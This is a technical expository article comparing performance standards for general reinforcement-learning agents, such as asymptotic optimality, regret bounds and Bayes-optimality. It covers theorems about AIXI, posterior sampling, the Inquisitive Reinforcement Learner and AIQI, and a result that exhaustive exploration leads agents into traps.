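# Asymptotic optimality and regret bounds as standards for general reinforcement-learning agents

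## Agents, environments and the ways of scoring them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial-intelligence research that studies agents learning from reward. An agent (a program, a robot, or an idealised decision-maker on paper) acts, observes what happens, receives a reward, and acts again. The reward is a number that measures how well things are going. In the general form of the problem, the agent doesn't know the rules of its environment at first, and those rules can be almost anything. This makes good performance hard to define. An agent that knew the rules could compute the best course of action and follow it, but one that doesn't will make some mistakes it couldn't have avoided, however clever it is. A standard of performance therefore has to specify which mistakes count against the agent.

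In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the theory of AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to act reliably on human values), published a research agenda built around proofs that an agent loses little through its initial ignorance. Comments on the agenda compared that standard with the simpler one of maximising expected utility under fixed initial beliefs, and Kosoy considered a position between the two but did not favour it. She reviewed the programme in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023).

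### Histories, policies and environments

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) uses the usual formal setting, which comes from Marcus Hutter, the founder of this line of theory. At each time step, the agent takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward. The history is the full list of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that picks the agent's next action given the history, possibly with some randomness. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given the history and the agent's latest action.

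This definition allows an environment to have unlimited memory. Most work on reinforcement learning assumes a Markov decision process, in which the next observation and reward depend only on the latest observation and action. The multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines, is simpler still because the payout depends only on the lever just pulled. But in a general environment, something the agent did on its first day may determine what happens on its thousandth, and the agent may never see the same situation twice.

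The setting has one built-in restriction, which Leike calls dualism. The agent and environment are separate, and they affect each other only through the agent's actions and the observations and rewards the environment returns. This is accurate for a program playing chess but less accurate for a robot whose hardware is part of the world it acts on.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1. This assumption loses little generality, because stretching or shifting a bounded reward scale does not change which policies are best. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) lets the agent maximise any utility function defined on histories and treats an external reward signal as a special case. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) drops rewards altogether but requires the utility function to be continuous, meaning that as a history lengthens,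 the utilities of all its possible continuations must converge to a single number. Without some such condition, there may be no best policy. Either side of the dispute over standards could therefore state its case in terms of reward or utility.

### Value and the length of the view

A sum of rewards over an endless future may be infinite, so theorists discount. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. After a history h, the value of a policy π in an environment μ is

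V(π, μ; h) = (1 − γ) · E[ r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + … ]

where r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards that follow h, and E is the average over everything that π and μ might produce together. The factor (1 − γ) is there for normalisation. Since 1 + γ + γ² + … adds up to 1/(1 − γ), an agent that receives reward 1 at every step has value exactly 1, an agent that receives nothing has value 0, and all others fall between.

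How far ahead such an agent effectively looks depends on γ. The effective horizon is the number of steps that contains all but a small fraction ε of the total weight. For a constant γ, it is the smallest H with γᴴ ≤ ε. With ε at 5 per cent, an agent with γ = 0.9 looks about 29 steps ahead, one with γ = 0.99 about 300, and one with γ = 0.999 about 3,000. Letting γ approach 1 therefore means considering agents that look further and further ahead. A constant γ keeps the horizon the same throughout the agent's life, but under other ways of discounting the horizon can grow. If step t has weight 1/t², for instance, Leike's formula gives a horizon of about 19 times the number of steps the agent has already lived (again with ε at 5 per cent).

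The informed optimum is the highest value that any policy can reach in μ. It is "informed" because only an agent that knows μ could be sure of choosing a policy that reaches it. One can measure it from the start or from a later history. Which of the two a standard uses matters a good deal, because the optimum from a later history already reflects any damage or good fortune in that history.

### Beliefs about the environment

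An agent that does not know its environment can express its beliefs about it as a prior, which gives each possible environment a probability, or weight, before the agent has observed anything. After each step, the agent multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment assigned to the latest observation and reward, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Environments that assigned a higher probability to what happened gain weight relative to the others.

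The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected value when environments are weighted by the prior. After any history, it maximises expected value under the updated weights. Because discounting with a constant γ is consistent over time, its choices match what the agent would have planned at the outset for that history. Leike points out that the policy explores whenever the expected gain from the information outweighs the expected loss of reward, although people sometimes describe it as only exploiting what it already knows. It may still leave some parts of its world unexplored for ever.

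AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent for an extremely wide prior. Hutter introduced it in 2000 by combining Bayesian reinforcement learning with Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that weights every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. Its prior covers all computable environments, and some whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below. Each environment has a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so ten extra bits cut the weight about a thousandfold. AIXI maximises expected total reward averaged over all these environments, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts it, and the same average serves as a measure of intelligence on which AIXI scores highest by definition. AIXI is incomputable, so no computer can run it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) nevertheless describes it as a theoretical gold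 standard for a single agent, chiefly because it is hard to think of a more general set of environments. The same paper notes that AIXI may never converge on optimal behaviour if its prior is badly chosen.

### The benchmark

Every standard of performance compares the agent with a benchmark, and a small example shows how much the choice of benchmark matters. Suppose a machine has two levers. In one possible environment, the left lever pays 1 on every pull and the right lever pays nothing. In the other, the payoffs are reversed. The agent considers the two environments equally likely. It pulls the left lever first, sees whether it pays, and from then on pulls only the lever that pays.

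The agent has value 1, the maximum possible, if the left lever is the good one, and value γ if the right lever is, because it then misses a single reward.

Counted from the start, the unlucky agent's reward is 1 − γ less than the informed optimum, a shortfall of 0.01 when γ is 0.99. This shortfall is the agent's regret. The agent cannot recover the lost reward, however well it does later.

Another measure ignores earlier losses and compares the agent at each step with a perfectly informed agent in the same position. After one pull, the agent acts as the informed agent would, so its shortfall is zero from the second step on. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) calls this shortfall the global optimality gap, and identifies its convergence to zero with asymptotic optimality.

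The Bayes-optimal policy is a less demanding benchmark. If the two environments are equally likely, no policy has an expected value above (1 + γ)/2. The agent in the example attains this value, so by this measure it made no mistake, even when it pulled the wrong lever.

Regret and the Bayes-optimal benchmark have a simple relation. Bayesian regret is regret averaged over environments according to the prior, and it splits into two parts:

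Bayesian regret of π = (average informed optimum − Bayes-optimal value) + (Bayes-optimal value − average value of π)

Leike proves an inequality which implies that the first bracket is never negative. This bracket is the loss from not knowing the environment, and no policy can lower it. In the lever example it equals (1 − γ)/2. The agent's choices affect only the second bracket, which is zero if the agent is Bayes-optimal. Even then, its Bayesian regret is small only if the first bracket is small, which depends on the prior and the environments in it. Much of the disagreement between Kosoy and her critic is about what to do when the first bracket is not small.

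### The form of the claim

The other choice is what to claim about the shortfall. One can prove that it vanishes as time passes, that it vanishes as γ goes to 1, or that it stays below a specific bound.

A limit in time describes the eventual behaviour of one agent with a fixed γ that runs for ever. It sets no deadline for learning and does not depend on early rewards, although discounting gives those the most weight. With γ = 0.99, the first 300 steps carry about 95 per cent of the total discount weight. An agent that needs those steps to learn its environment can act perfectly afterwards and still have lost nearly all the value available to it.

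A limit in γ concerns a family of agents, one for each value of γ, and scores each over its entire life. The policy may differ from one γ to the next, since a designer who knows the horizon is long can let the agent explore more. If an agent spends its first 300 steps learning, those steps carry only about 3 per cent of the total discount weight when γ is 0.9999, and a vanishing share as γ goes to 1. Kosoy preferred a limit in γ because, she argued, using a limit in time means giving up on most of the utility.

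A regret bound is a proved upper limit on regret, usually as a function of time or of the discount factor. For bounds in terms of time, theorists often sum rewards without discounting. If such a bound grows with the square root of the number of steps, the average regret per step shrinks towards zero at a known rate. Leike's condition of sublinear regret also requires this average to shrink towards zero, but doesn't specify a rate. With discounting, the corresponding condition is that normalised regret goes to zero as the discount factor γ goes to 1. A set of environments is called learnable if a single learning rule meets this condition in all of them.

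The standards at issue combine the two choices as follows.

| Standard | Benchmark | Form of the claim | Role of the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic optimality | Informed optimum from the agent's present situation | Shortfall goes to zero as time passes, in every environment of a class | None in the definition |
| Regret bound | Informed optimum from the start | Proved ceiling on the shortfall, as a function of time or of γ | Needed only for Bayesian regret |
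| Asymptotic Bayes-optimality | Bayes-optimal policy | Shortfall, averaged over the prior, goes to zero as γ goes to 1 | Fixes the benchmark |
| Bayes-optimality | Bayes-optimal policy | No shortfall, at the γ the agent actually has | Fixes the benchmark |

The table includes asymptotic Bayes-optimality because the exact Bayes-optimal policy is intractable to compute. Kosoy pointed out that this is true even for a handful of hypotheses, each a small Markov decision process, so a feasible algorithm can at most come close to Bayes-optimality.

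An agent is "probably approximately correct" if, after a number of steps fixed in advance, it stays within ε of the informed optimum from its present situation with high probability. This is asymptotic optimality with a time bound, and Leike doubts that anyone can prove it for very large classes of environments. His thesis lists eight notions of optimality. Catt (2022) gives a similar list in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* and remarks that some of the notions are too strong to achieve and others too weak to be useful.

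Requiring an agent to be optimal in the true environment from the first step is too strong a standard, since the agent would have to know that environment already. Pareto optimality is too weak. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, and Leike proves that every policy meets this standard in the class of all computable environments. If a second policy is to be superior to a first, the two must differ at some point. But there is a computable environment that leads to that point, then gives reward 1 forever after an action that the first policy is more likely to take than the second, and 0 forever after any other action. The second policy does worse there, so it is not superior. A standard that separates good agents from bad ones must therefore either weight the environments or leave some of them out.

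The phrase "asymptotic optimality" has several meanings in the 2018 exchange. The literature on general reinforcement learning uses it in the sense given in the table, though some definitions require the shortfall itself to vanish and others, including the one Aslanides and colleagues use, require only that its average over time vanish. Kosoy said that she too favoured a form of asymptotic optimality, but explained that she meant a limit in γ, which puts her position in the row for regret bounds. Her critic proposed to "give up on asymptotic optimality", meaning any guarantee of near-optimal performance across a broad class of environments. In reply, Kosoy considered what would follow from giving up regret bounds and keeping only algorithms that "asymptotically approach Bayes-optimality", which is yet another standard. The critic replied that this was not the proposal either. These distinctions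 matter because an objection to optimality in the limit of time may not apply to a regret bound.

### Two buttons

Kosoy's test case in the exchange was a panel with two buttons, A and B. One sends the agent to Heaven and the other to Hell, and the agent can find out which is which only by pressing one. If it presses neither within one minute, it goes to Hell.

Heaven gives reward 1 at every step for ever, and Hell gives reward 0 at every step for ever. Leike uses "hell" in the same sense. The agent is in one of two possible environments. In environment X, button A leads to Heaven and button B to Hell. In environment Y, it is the other way round. Until the agent presses a button, X and Y produce exactly the same observations and rewards, so waiting does not change its beliefs about which environment it is in.

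The panel looks much like the machine with two levers, but only the panel has a trap, which is an action that loses long-term value no later action can win back. Comparing the informed optimum just before and just after an action shows whether it is a trap. Pulling the wrong lever loses one reward, or 1 − γ in normalised value, which goes to zero as γ goes to 1, so it is not a trap. Pressing B in environment X is a trap because it takes the informed optimum from 1 to 0 for every γ, and even an agent that knew everything could not recover the loss.

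Which actions are traps depends on the environment. B is a trap in X, A is a trap in Y, and letting the minute run out is a trap in both. An unavoidable outcome does not make an action a trap, however bad it is. If the universe will run down whatever the agent does, no action loses value by leading there. At a fixed discount factor γ, whether an action is a trap becomes a matter of degree. A very short-sighted agent with γ = 0.5 loses half of its total value by pulling the wrong lever once. Kosoy suggested that, in this setting, an action should be called a trap when it loses a substantial fraction of the value.

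She also pointed out that, under this definition, whether pressing A risks a trap depends on how much of the uncertainty one attributes to the agent's ignorance of the world and how much to chance in the world itself. Suppose a fair coin inside the environment decides where each button leads. Then there is only one environment, and even an agent that knew it perfectly would face even odds. Its informed optimum would be 1/2 whichever button it pressed, so neither button would be a trap. Yet an agent that is certain that the coin decides expects exactly the same observations and rewards, with the same probabilities, as an agent that gives X and Y equal probability.

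## Asymptotic optimality, the agents that reach it and what it costs them

An agent is asymptotically optimal if it eventually becomes optimal in every environment of some large class, usually all the computable ones. Between 2010 and 2019, theorists showed that AIXI doesn't meet this standard but that several agents that explore more do. In a world with traps, however, the extra exploration tends to get these agents caught in one.

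### Three definitions

Let hₜ be the history before step t. At step t, the shortfall of a policy π in an environment μ is

Dₜ = V*(μ; hₜ) − V(π, μ; hₜ)

where V* is the informed optimum. Dₜ lies between 0 and 1, and it is random because the history is random. The literature has several ways of requiring it to vanish:

- strong asymptotic optimality: Dₜ → 0 with probability 1
- weak asymptotic optimality: (D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₜ)/t → 0 with probability 1
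- asymptotic optimality in mean: E[Dₜ] → 0

A policy has one of these properties in a class of environments if the condition holds in every member of the class, on the histories that the policy itself produces there.

On a machine with two levers, the strong version requires the probability of pulling the better lever to go to 1, while the weak version requires only that the share of pulls on the better lever go to 1. A weakly optimal agent can therefore make serious mistakes forever, as long as the share of steps with such mistakes goes to zero. An agent that is optimal in mean can also make infinitely many serious mistakes, as long as the probability of making one at step t goes to zero as t grows.

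Strong asymptotic optimality implies both weak asymptotic optimality and asymptotic optimality in mean, but neither of those implies the other. An agent that plays badly at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and perfectly otherwise, is weakly optimal but not optimal in mean, because its expected shortfall at those steps never shrinks. Suppose another agent plays perfectly except that, for each k, it has an independent probability of 1/k of playing badly throughout the stretch from step 2ᵏ to step 2ᵏ⁺¹. This agent is optimal in mean because its expected shortfall goes to zero. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … diverges, so the agent will almost surely have infinitely many bad stretches. Each stretch is as long as all the steps before it, so the agent's average shortfall keeps rising again and the agent isn't weakly optimal.

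### The impossibility result of 2011

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves that, for every computable discount function, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments. A deterministic policy always takes the same action after a given history. Lattimore and Hutter restricted the class to computable environments on the hypothesis that the universe is computable.

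The proof uses an environment where the only two actions are up, which always gives a reward of 1/2, and down, which always gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must eventually play up nearly all the time. It can still try down occasionally, but after some step T it can never again play down for a stretch that holds a quarter of the discount weight. If such stretches kept recurring, its shortfall would keep returning to at least 1/8. With γ = 0.99, such a stretch is 29 steps long.

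Now consider a second environment, which matches the first until step T. After that, 29 downs in a row unlock a reward of 1 for every later down. The policy never plays 29 downs in a row, so it never encounters the difference between the two environments and behaves the same in both. Its value is at most 1/2. An agent that knew the environment would unlock the higher reward and have a value of about 3/4, even counting the reward it gives up during the run. The policy's shortfall never drops below about 1/4. T is a fixed number that a program can contain, so the second environment is computable and belongs to the class.

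The weak version lets a policy go on exploring as long as exploration takes up a shrinking share of its time. Whether this is enough depends on the discount function. With a constant γ, a test like the run of 29 downs has a fixed length, and an agent can repeat it forever with negligible average loss. If step k instead has weight 1/(k(k+1)), half the remaining weight at step t lies beyond step 2t, so the agent's horizon is about t steps and keeps growing. Lattimore and Hutter thought such growing horizons were worth studying, partly because people generally become less short-sighted with age.

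With this discount function, an environment can require an agent to play "down" at every step from t to 2t before the higher reward appears. A policy that runs this test infinitely often has spent half its steps on the latest test each time it finishes one, so its average shortfall doesn't vanish in an environment where the higher reward never appears. A policy that eventually stops testing fails in an environment where one more test would have reached the higher reward. Lattimore and Hutter concluded that no policy, computable or not, is even weakly optimal with this discount function.

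They also proved that no computable deterministic policy is weakly optimal in this class, whatever the discount function. An environment can run the policy's program to predict its next action and give reward 1 for any other action. The policy then has value 0, while the informed optimum is 1. Such an environment is about as complex as the policy it defeats, and they thought it unlikely to occur unless the world is adversarial or contains other learning agents. Still, the agents that succeed in the full class are mathematical ideals, like AIXI.

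### Why AIXI falls short

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, but Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010. According to Lattimore and Hutter, his result covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior, and the key idea of the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. The result surprised researchers, who had assumed that a Bayesian agent strikes the right balance between exploring and using what it knows.

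Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give a simple example of an agent with γ = 0.9 and two actions. The first action always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second action never giving a reward. It divides the other half among i = 0, 1, 2, …, assigning each probability 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)), so i = 0 gets 1/4 and i = 1 gets 1/12.

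Exploring is worthwhile at the start. If the agent tries the second action at step 0 and goes back to the first if it fails, its expected value is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875. If it never tries the second action, its value is 0.5. But suppose the agent tries the second action at step 100 and receives nothing. This rules out every i up to 100, and the probability that the action never yields a reward rises to 102/103. Trying again now has an expected value of at most (102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455. This is less than the certain 0.5 from the first action, so the agent never tries again. If the second action yields a reward from step 1,000 onward, the agent will get half the informed optimum from then on.

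Given its beliefs, the agent is right to stop, because it assigns less than 1 per cent of the weight to environments where stopping is a mistake. But asymptotic optimality requires success in every environment in the class, however improbable the agent considers it.

AIXI does learn in narrower classes of environments. A policy is self-optimising in a class if its shortfall goes to zero on every infinite history, including histories that another policy produced. This property is stronger than asymptotic optimality, and Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has it in every class where some policy does.

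### Exploring in bursts

To succeed where AIXI fails, an agent must never stop exploring, and it must sometimes explore long enough to complete a test as long as its horizon. Lattimore and Hutter built such an agent for a constant γ. It has a list of all deterministic computable environments, and at each step it takes the best action for the first one that fits its history. But at step t it also has a 1/t chance of starting a burst of exploration, which lasts about log t steps and during which it chooses actions by tossing a coin.

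The agent's working model can only move down the list, and it can't move past the true environment, which always fits the history. So the agent settles on one model for good. Suppose this model's best policy had a lasting average shortfall in the true environment. Infinitely many bursts would then begin at moments when the true best policy would do better. In a burst of at least h steps, for some fixed h, the coin tosses have a fixed chance, about 1 in 2ʰ, of matching the true best policy for h steps. Over infinitely many bursts, such a match is certain to occur. It would produce an observation or reward that the model doesn't allow, and the agent would drop the model. Since the agent has settled on this model for good, the shortfall can't last.

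The expected number of exploratory steps up to step n grows roughly as (log n)²/2, which is only about a hundred in the first million steps. The agent is therefore weakly optimal with probability 1. It isn't computable, because no program can reliably find the first environment on the list that fits a history.

### Posterior sampling

Coin tosses are a crude way to explore, and the burst agent handles only deterministic environments. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that posterior sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class that contains the true environment, even if the environments are stochastic or contain traps.

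At the start of each round, the agent draws one environment at random, with probabilities equal to its current weights. It then follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, updating the weights as it goes. The fraction ε of the discount weight that lies beyond the horizon shrinks towards zero over time, so later rounds cover more of the discount weight.

The weight of the true environment doesn't go to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it, along with any other environment that keeps its weight. The agent therefore tries the best policy for each of these environments again and again, and any environment that predicts the results incorrectly loses weight. In the long run, the environments that keep their weight must agree with the true one about the results of all these policies, including the policy that is actually best.

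Suppose the agent now draws a survivor, ρ. The best policy for the true environment has almost the same value in ρ. The best policy for ρ does at least as well in ρ, and its value in the true environment is almost the same as its value in ρ. The agent follows this second policy after the draw, so it acts nearly optimally in the true environment.

The length of the rounds matters for this proof. Suppose a surviving environment keeps a weight of at least w, and its best policy takes m steps to show whether it works. If the agent looks ahead from the middle of a round, those steps may extend into the next round. The agent must then draw the environment in both rounds to carry out the whole policy, which has a probability of at least w². If it drew afresh at every step, it might have to draw the same environment m times in a row, and the proof could guarantee only a probability of wᵐ. With w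 = 0.1 and m = 300, w² is 1 in 100 and wᵐ is 1 in 10³⁰⁰. When the horizon grows over time, wᵐ goes to zero and this line of proof fails. According to Leike and colleagues, an earlier convergence proof for an agent that redraws at every step needed a finite class of environments and two further assumptions, which they considered arguably quite strong.

Convergence in mean allows the agent to keep drawing bad environments forever, though more and more rarely. Each time it does, it must follow a poor policy for a whole round, and its shortfall rises. An agent that meets the strong standard would improve on this.

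### The Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq. Inq normally takes the Bayes-optimal action, but it sometimes explores, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn.

The authors measure learning by how far the agent's weights move. If an environment has weight w before an observation and w′ after it, the information gain is the sum of w′·log(w′/w) over all environments. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length m. An m-step expedition is the plan for the next m steps with the highest expected information gain, which we can call G. At each step, the chance that Inq takes the action prescribed by a given m-step expedition is

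min{ 1/(m²(m+1)), η·G }

where η is a constant. The first term keeps the total chance of exploring from exceeding 1, and the second makes exploration rarer as there is less to learn. Inq also considers expeditions that it could have begun up to m − 1 steps earlier, since otherwise it could never complete one.

Inq decides at every step whether to continue an expedition, so to complete one of ten steps it has to choose the expedition's next action ten separate times. This makes the strong result possible, because a policy's value is an average over the agent's own future random choices. Even halfway through an expedition, an experienced Inq will most likely return to the Bayes-optimal action at the next step, so its value from that point is still close to the optimum. If an agent committed to long expeditions instead, its value would drop each time it began one.

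The proof relies on the finite entropy of Inq's prior, which limits how much information Inq can expect to gain. If Inq kept a substantial chance of exploring forever, it would exceed that limit. Its chance of exploring must therefore go to zero, and given the formula, this can happen only if even the most informative expedition would yield almost no new information. At that point, Inq correctly predicts the result of every course of action over any fixed number of steps, so the action it considers best is nearly optimal. With probability 1, its shortfall goes to zero in every computable environment, including those that involve chance.

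This does not contradict the 2011 theorem, which covers only deterministic policies. A deterministic policy that meets the strong standard in the first environment has a last step at which it begins a long run of downs, and the second environment changes its payoffs after that step. A random policy need not have such a step. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores more and more rarely, but it still explores infinitely often because these probabilities sum to infinity. Lattimore and Hutter had said that a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop exploring, but when the agent chooses randomly, it is enough for the probability of exploring to go to zero.

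The result needs a bounded horizon, which a constant γ provides. If Inq became more far-sighted over time, its horizon might grow faster than its knowledge. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in this class. Inq isn't computable, and they point out that no computable policy, even a stochastic one, can be strongly optimal in all computable environments.

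Experiments also tested a simplified Inq on square grids in which one cell gave a reward three times out of four, using a planning horizon of six steps. On a 10 × 10 grid, Inq did about as well as posterior sampling and BayesExp, an earlier agent that explores whenever the expected information gain exceeds a falling threshold. On a 20 × 20 grid, Inq and BayesExp did better than posterior sampling, probably because posterior sampling often drew an environment whose reward lay beyond the planning horizon and then moved at random. These experiments compare ways of searching a grid and have little bearing on the theorem, which concerns an unlimited future and a very large class of environments.

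### An agent without a model of the world

*A Model-Free Universal AI* presents AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), an agent that, unlike those discussed so far, holds no beliefs about environments and predicts only its own future rewards. For each available action, it predicts the discounted reward it will collect over the next H steps if it takes that action and then acts as usual. It combines the outputs of many candidate predictors, weighting each by how well it has predicted so far. It takes the action with the highest predicted reward with probability 1 − τ and a random action with probability τ.

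An action's result takes H steps to arrive, so AIQI can't add it to its history immediately. Instead, it uses N separate predictors, where N is at least H, and each one works with the results from every Nth step. The predictors take turns, so at every step one of them has all the results it needs.

AIQI's guarantee is slightly weaker than Inq's. For any tolerance ε above zero, one can choose AIQI's settings so that, in every environment of the class, its shortfall eventually stays below any given level above ε, with probability 1. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires an H of 917 steps, an N of at least 1,307, and a random action no more than once in 10,000 steps on average.

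The tolerance can't be zero, because AIQI never lowers its rate of random action. Lowering it could make the agent explore too rarely when there is something to learn, a problem Cohen and colleagues point out for simple random exploration in general. If an agent acts at random with probability 1/t, and an opportunity to learn something arises only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the expected number of random actions at those steps is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which totals only 1 over the agent's whole life. Inq avoids this problem because its exploration depends on what there is to learn.

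AIQI's theorem also assumes a "grain of truth", meaning that the candidates include the correct predictor of AIQI's own rewards. But which predictor is correct depends on how AIQI behaves, which depends on the candidates and their weights. The paper's solution to this circularity is a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will probably output, even when those programs use the device. If all the candidates and the environment can be described with such an oracle, the assumption holds. Inq doesn't need such an oracle because the true environment only has to be computable.

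With the same settings, AIQI's value also comes within ε of the Bayes-optimal value from its present situation. This limit is in time, for a fixed γ, so it differs from asymptotic Bayes-optimality as defined above. But AIQI isn't self-optimising. If it learns from a history that another policy produced, it learns to predict that policy's rewards, and then chooses actions that would be best for an agent that kept following that policy.

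### A standard without a deadline

An agent can therefore meet the standard, at least in theory. Some of the doubts about whether the standard is worth meeting come from the people who proved the theorems. Lattimore and Hutter conceded that in practice people usually care about more immediate behaviour. Asymptotic optimality sets no deadline, so Inq could begin with a million random actions and its shortfall would still go to zero.

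The burst agent's guarantee may take effect only after an extremely long time. To rule out a lasting average shortfall of 0.2 with γ = 0.99, the proof needs bursts of about 300 steps. A burst at step t lasts about log t steps, so bursts are this long only once t is around 10¹³⁰. Each burst then has about 1 chance in 2³⁰⁰ of choosing the right actions. The agent may well learn sooner in most environments, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem on posterior sampling doesn't give a rate either.

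### The panel with two buttons

A more basic problem with asymptotic optimality is that its benchmark ignores how the agent reached its current situation. Suppose the agent at the two-button panel presses the wrong button and goes to Hell. Its value is now 0, and so is the informed optimum from Hell. The shortfall is therefore 0 at every later step, and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal.

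Every other policy on the panel also counts as asymptotically optimal, so the standard doesn't separate good policies from bad ones on this problem. An agent that reaches Heaven has value 1, which is the optimum there. An agent that lets the minute run out ends up in Hell, where it also matches the optimum. Even if a reliable sign showed which button led to Heaven, an agent that ignored it and pressed the other button would still count as optimal.

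Lattimore and Hutter had already mentioned such a "hell" in 2011 and thought the problem was unavoidable when an agent learns in environments where it can't always return to where it was. The paper on Inq gives the example of an agent that destroys itself at the first step and receives 0 reward from then on. The paper concedes that this agent is optimal by its standard and not very useful, but argues that one can still ask a learner to make the best of whatever situation it is in. That is a reasonable requirement, but only as one among others.

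### Curiosity and the cat

Cohen and colleagues proved in a 2020 paper that an agent that is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments is bound to bring disaster on itself, as long as disaster remains possible. This is a more serious objection than the earlier one, that the standard tolerates disasters.

They make one assumption about the true environment, which they call No Heaven. Under this assumption, no course of action has a value that approaches 1, so an agent cannot receive near-perfect rewards forever. It may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, because a value near 1 requires near-maximal rewards over most of the horizon. The assumption is mild for most realistic tasks.

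An event that the agent might cause stays accessible if some recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed computable plan for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed positive probability. Otherwise, it becomes inaccessible. By the theorem, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal and the true environment satisfies No Heaven, then with probability 1 every such event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

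The event can be the agent's destruction. The paper deliberately leaves "destroyed" undefined, because the theorem holds for any definition. It could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. It could even mean that a particular person who reads the history judges that the agent seems to have been destroyed. An agent is "incapacitated" if its destruction has become inaccessible. The word suits an advanced agent acting in the world, because almost any powerful agent could find some way to destroy itself. The paper gives the example of mental hospitals, where staff know that even a pen gives a patient this capacity.

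The proof depends on a lemma called "Try Everything". Suppose that a situation keeps recurring, and that the agent has followed some plan in it only a finite number of times, say four. There is a computable environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the agent has followed the plan five times, and then gives the maximum reward forever. As long as the agent doesn't make the fifth attempt, it observes the same things in both environments. But in the second environment the attempt would have a value of 1, while the agent's actual value stays below 1 because of the No Heaven assumption. Its shortfall there never vanishes, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore make the fifth attempt and, by the same reasoning, every later one. This means it follows every computable plan, for any number of steps, infinitely often in every recurring situation.

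If destruction stays accessible, some plan has a probability of at least p of causing it each time. After j attempts, the agent's probability of having survived is at most (1 − p)ʲ. If p is 1 per cent, this bound is below 0.7 per cent after 500 attempts, and it goes to zero as the attempts continue.

As a child, one of the authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous. An asymptotically optimal agent in his place would have had to jump, because there is a computable world in which the jump works, and nothing observable from the ground would rule out that world.

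The theorem is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents. The event either happens or stops being accessible in situations that take up a positive share of the agent's time, so a weakly optimal agent could escape destruction if the opportunities for it became rare enough. But Cohen and colleagues add that posterior sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything, even when a heaven is within reach. The conclusion follows more directly for AIQI, a later agent. AIQI acts at random at a constant rate, so it has a fixed chance of carrying out any short plan each time the situation recurs, and it will eventually follow a fatal plan if one of them is fatal.

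### How much the theorem proves

The theorem doesn't give a time by which the agent will be destroyed, just as the positive theorems don't give a time by which it will have learned. The term "incapacitated" also covers some harmless outcomes, such as an agent settling where nothing nearby can hurt it and earning a reward of 0.9 forever. The paper acknowledges that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which has no way to destroy itself. So the theorem is alarming only if a capable agent is unlikely to reach lasting safety before its exploration kills it.

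In an online discussion with one of the authors, a reader raised another objection, that the theorem depends on a class that includes worlds where the laws of physics change tomorrow. The reader suggested that people know this won't happen and can do very well without such exhaustive exploration. The author replied that people are only fairly sure it won't. He argued that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty, an agent must either give up some knowledge, and possibly some good policies, or risk destruction. The reader is partly right, because an agent with a narrower class has fewer possible high-reward worlds to check. But someone has to decide which environments to leave out, and a wrong decision may exclude the true one.

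Another participant thought that a kind of safe exploration was still possible, in which an agent with a good model of its world explores where it is uncertain about the result but confident that no lasting harm will follow, as a person does when trying a new food. This seems right, but an agent that explores only in this way gives up asymptotic optimality in the full class, because it will never test the plans that its model predicts would be deadly.

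### Why not simply be Bayes-optimal?

Bayes-optimality looks like the better standard if asymptotic optimality forces an agent to take every risk and AIXI avoids this by ceasing to explore. Cohen and colleagues come close to saying so when they remark that AIXI may decide further exploration isn't worth the risk, and that this seems reasonable given their theorem. Yet they recommend that a mentor explore for the agent. In the same discussion, a reader asked why they hadn't concluded instead that people should replace asymptotic optimality with Bayes-optimality.

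The author answered that the simplest version of his proposal already includes a Bayes-optimal agent, with the mentor, or "parent", to help it. He said that such an agent balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but is not guaranteed to strike the right balance. How much it explores and learns depends entirely on its prior, and almost any policy is Bayes-optimal under some prior that covers all computable environments. If trusted people can steer the agent towards situations where learning and safety conflict less, it makes sense to have them do so.

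Someone else asked how to weaken the guarantee and still have something useful to prove, without falling back on maximising expected utility. The author thought there was no good answer, and could suggest only the paper's theorem about learning from a mentor.

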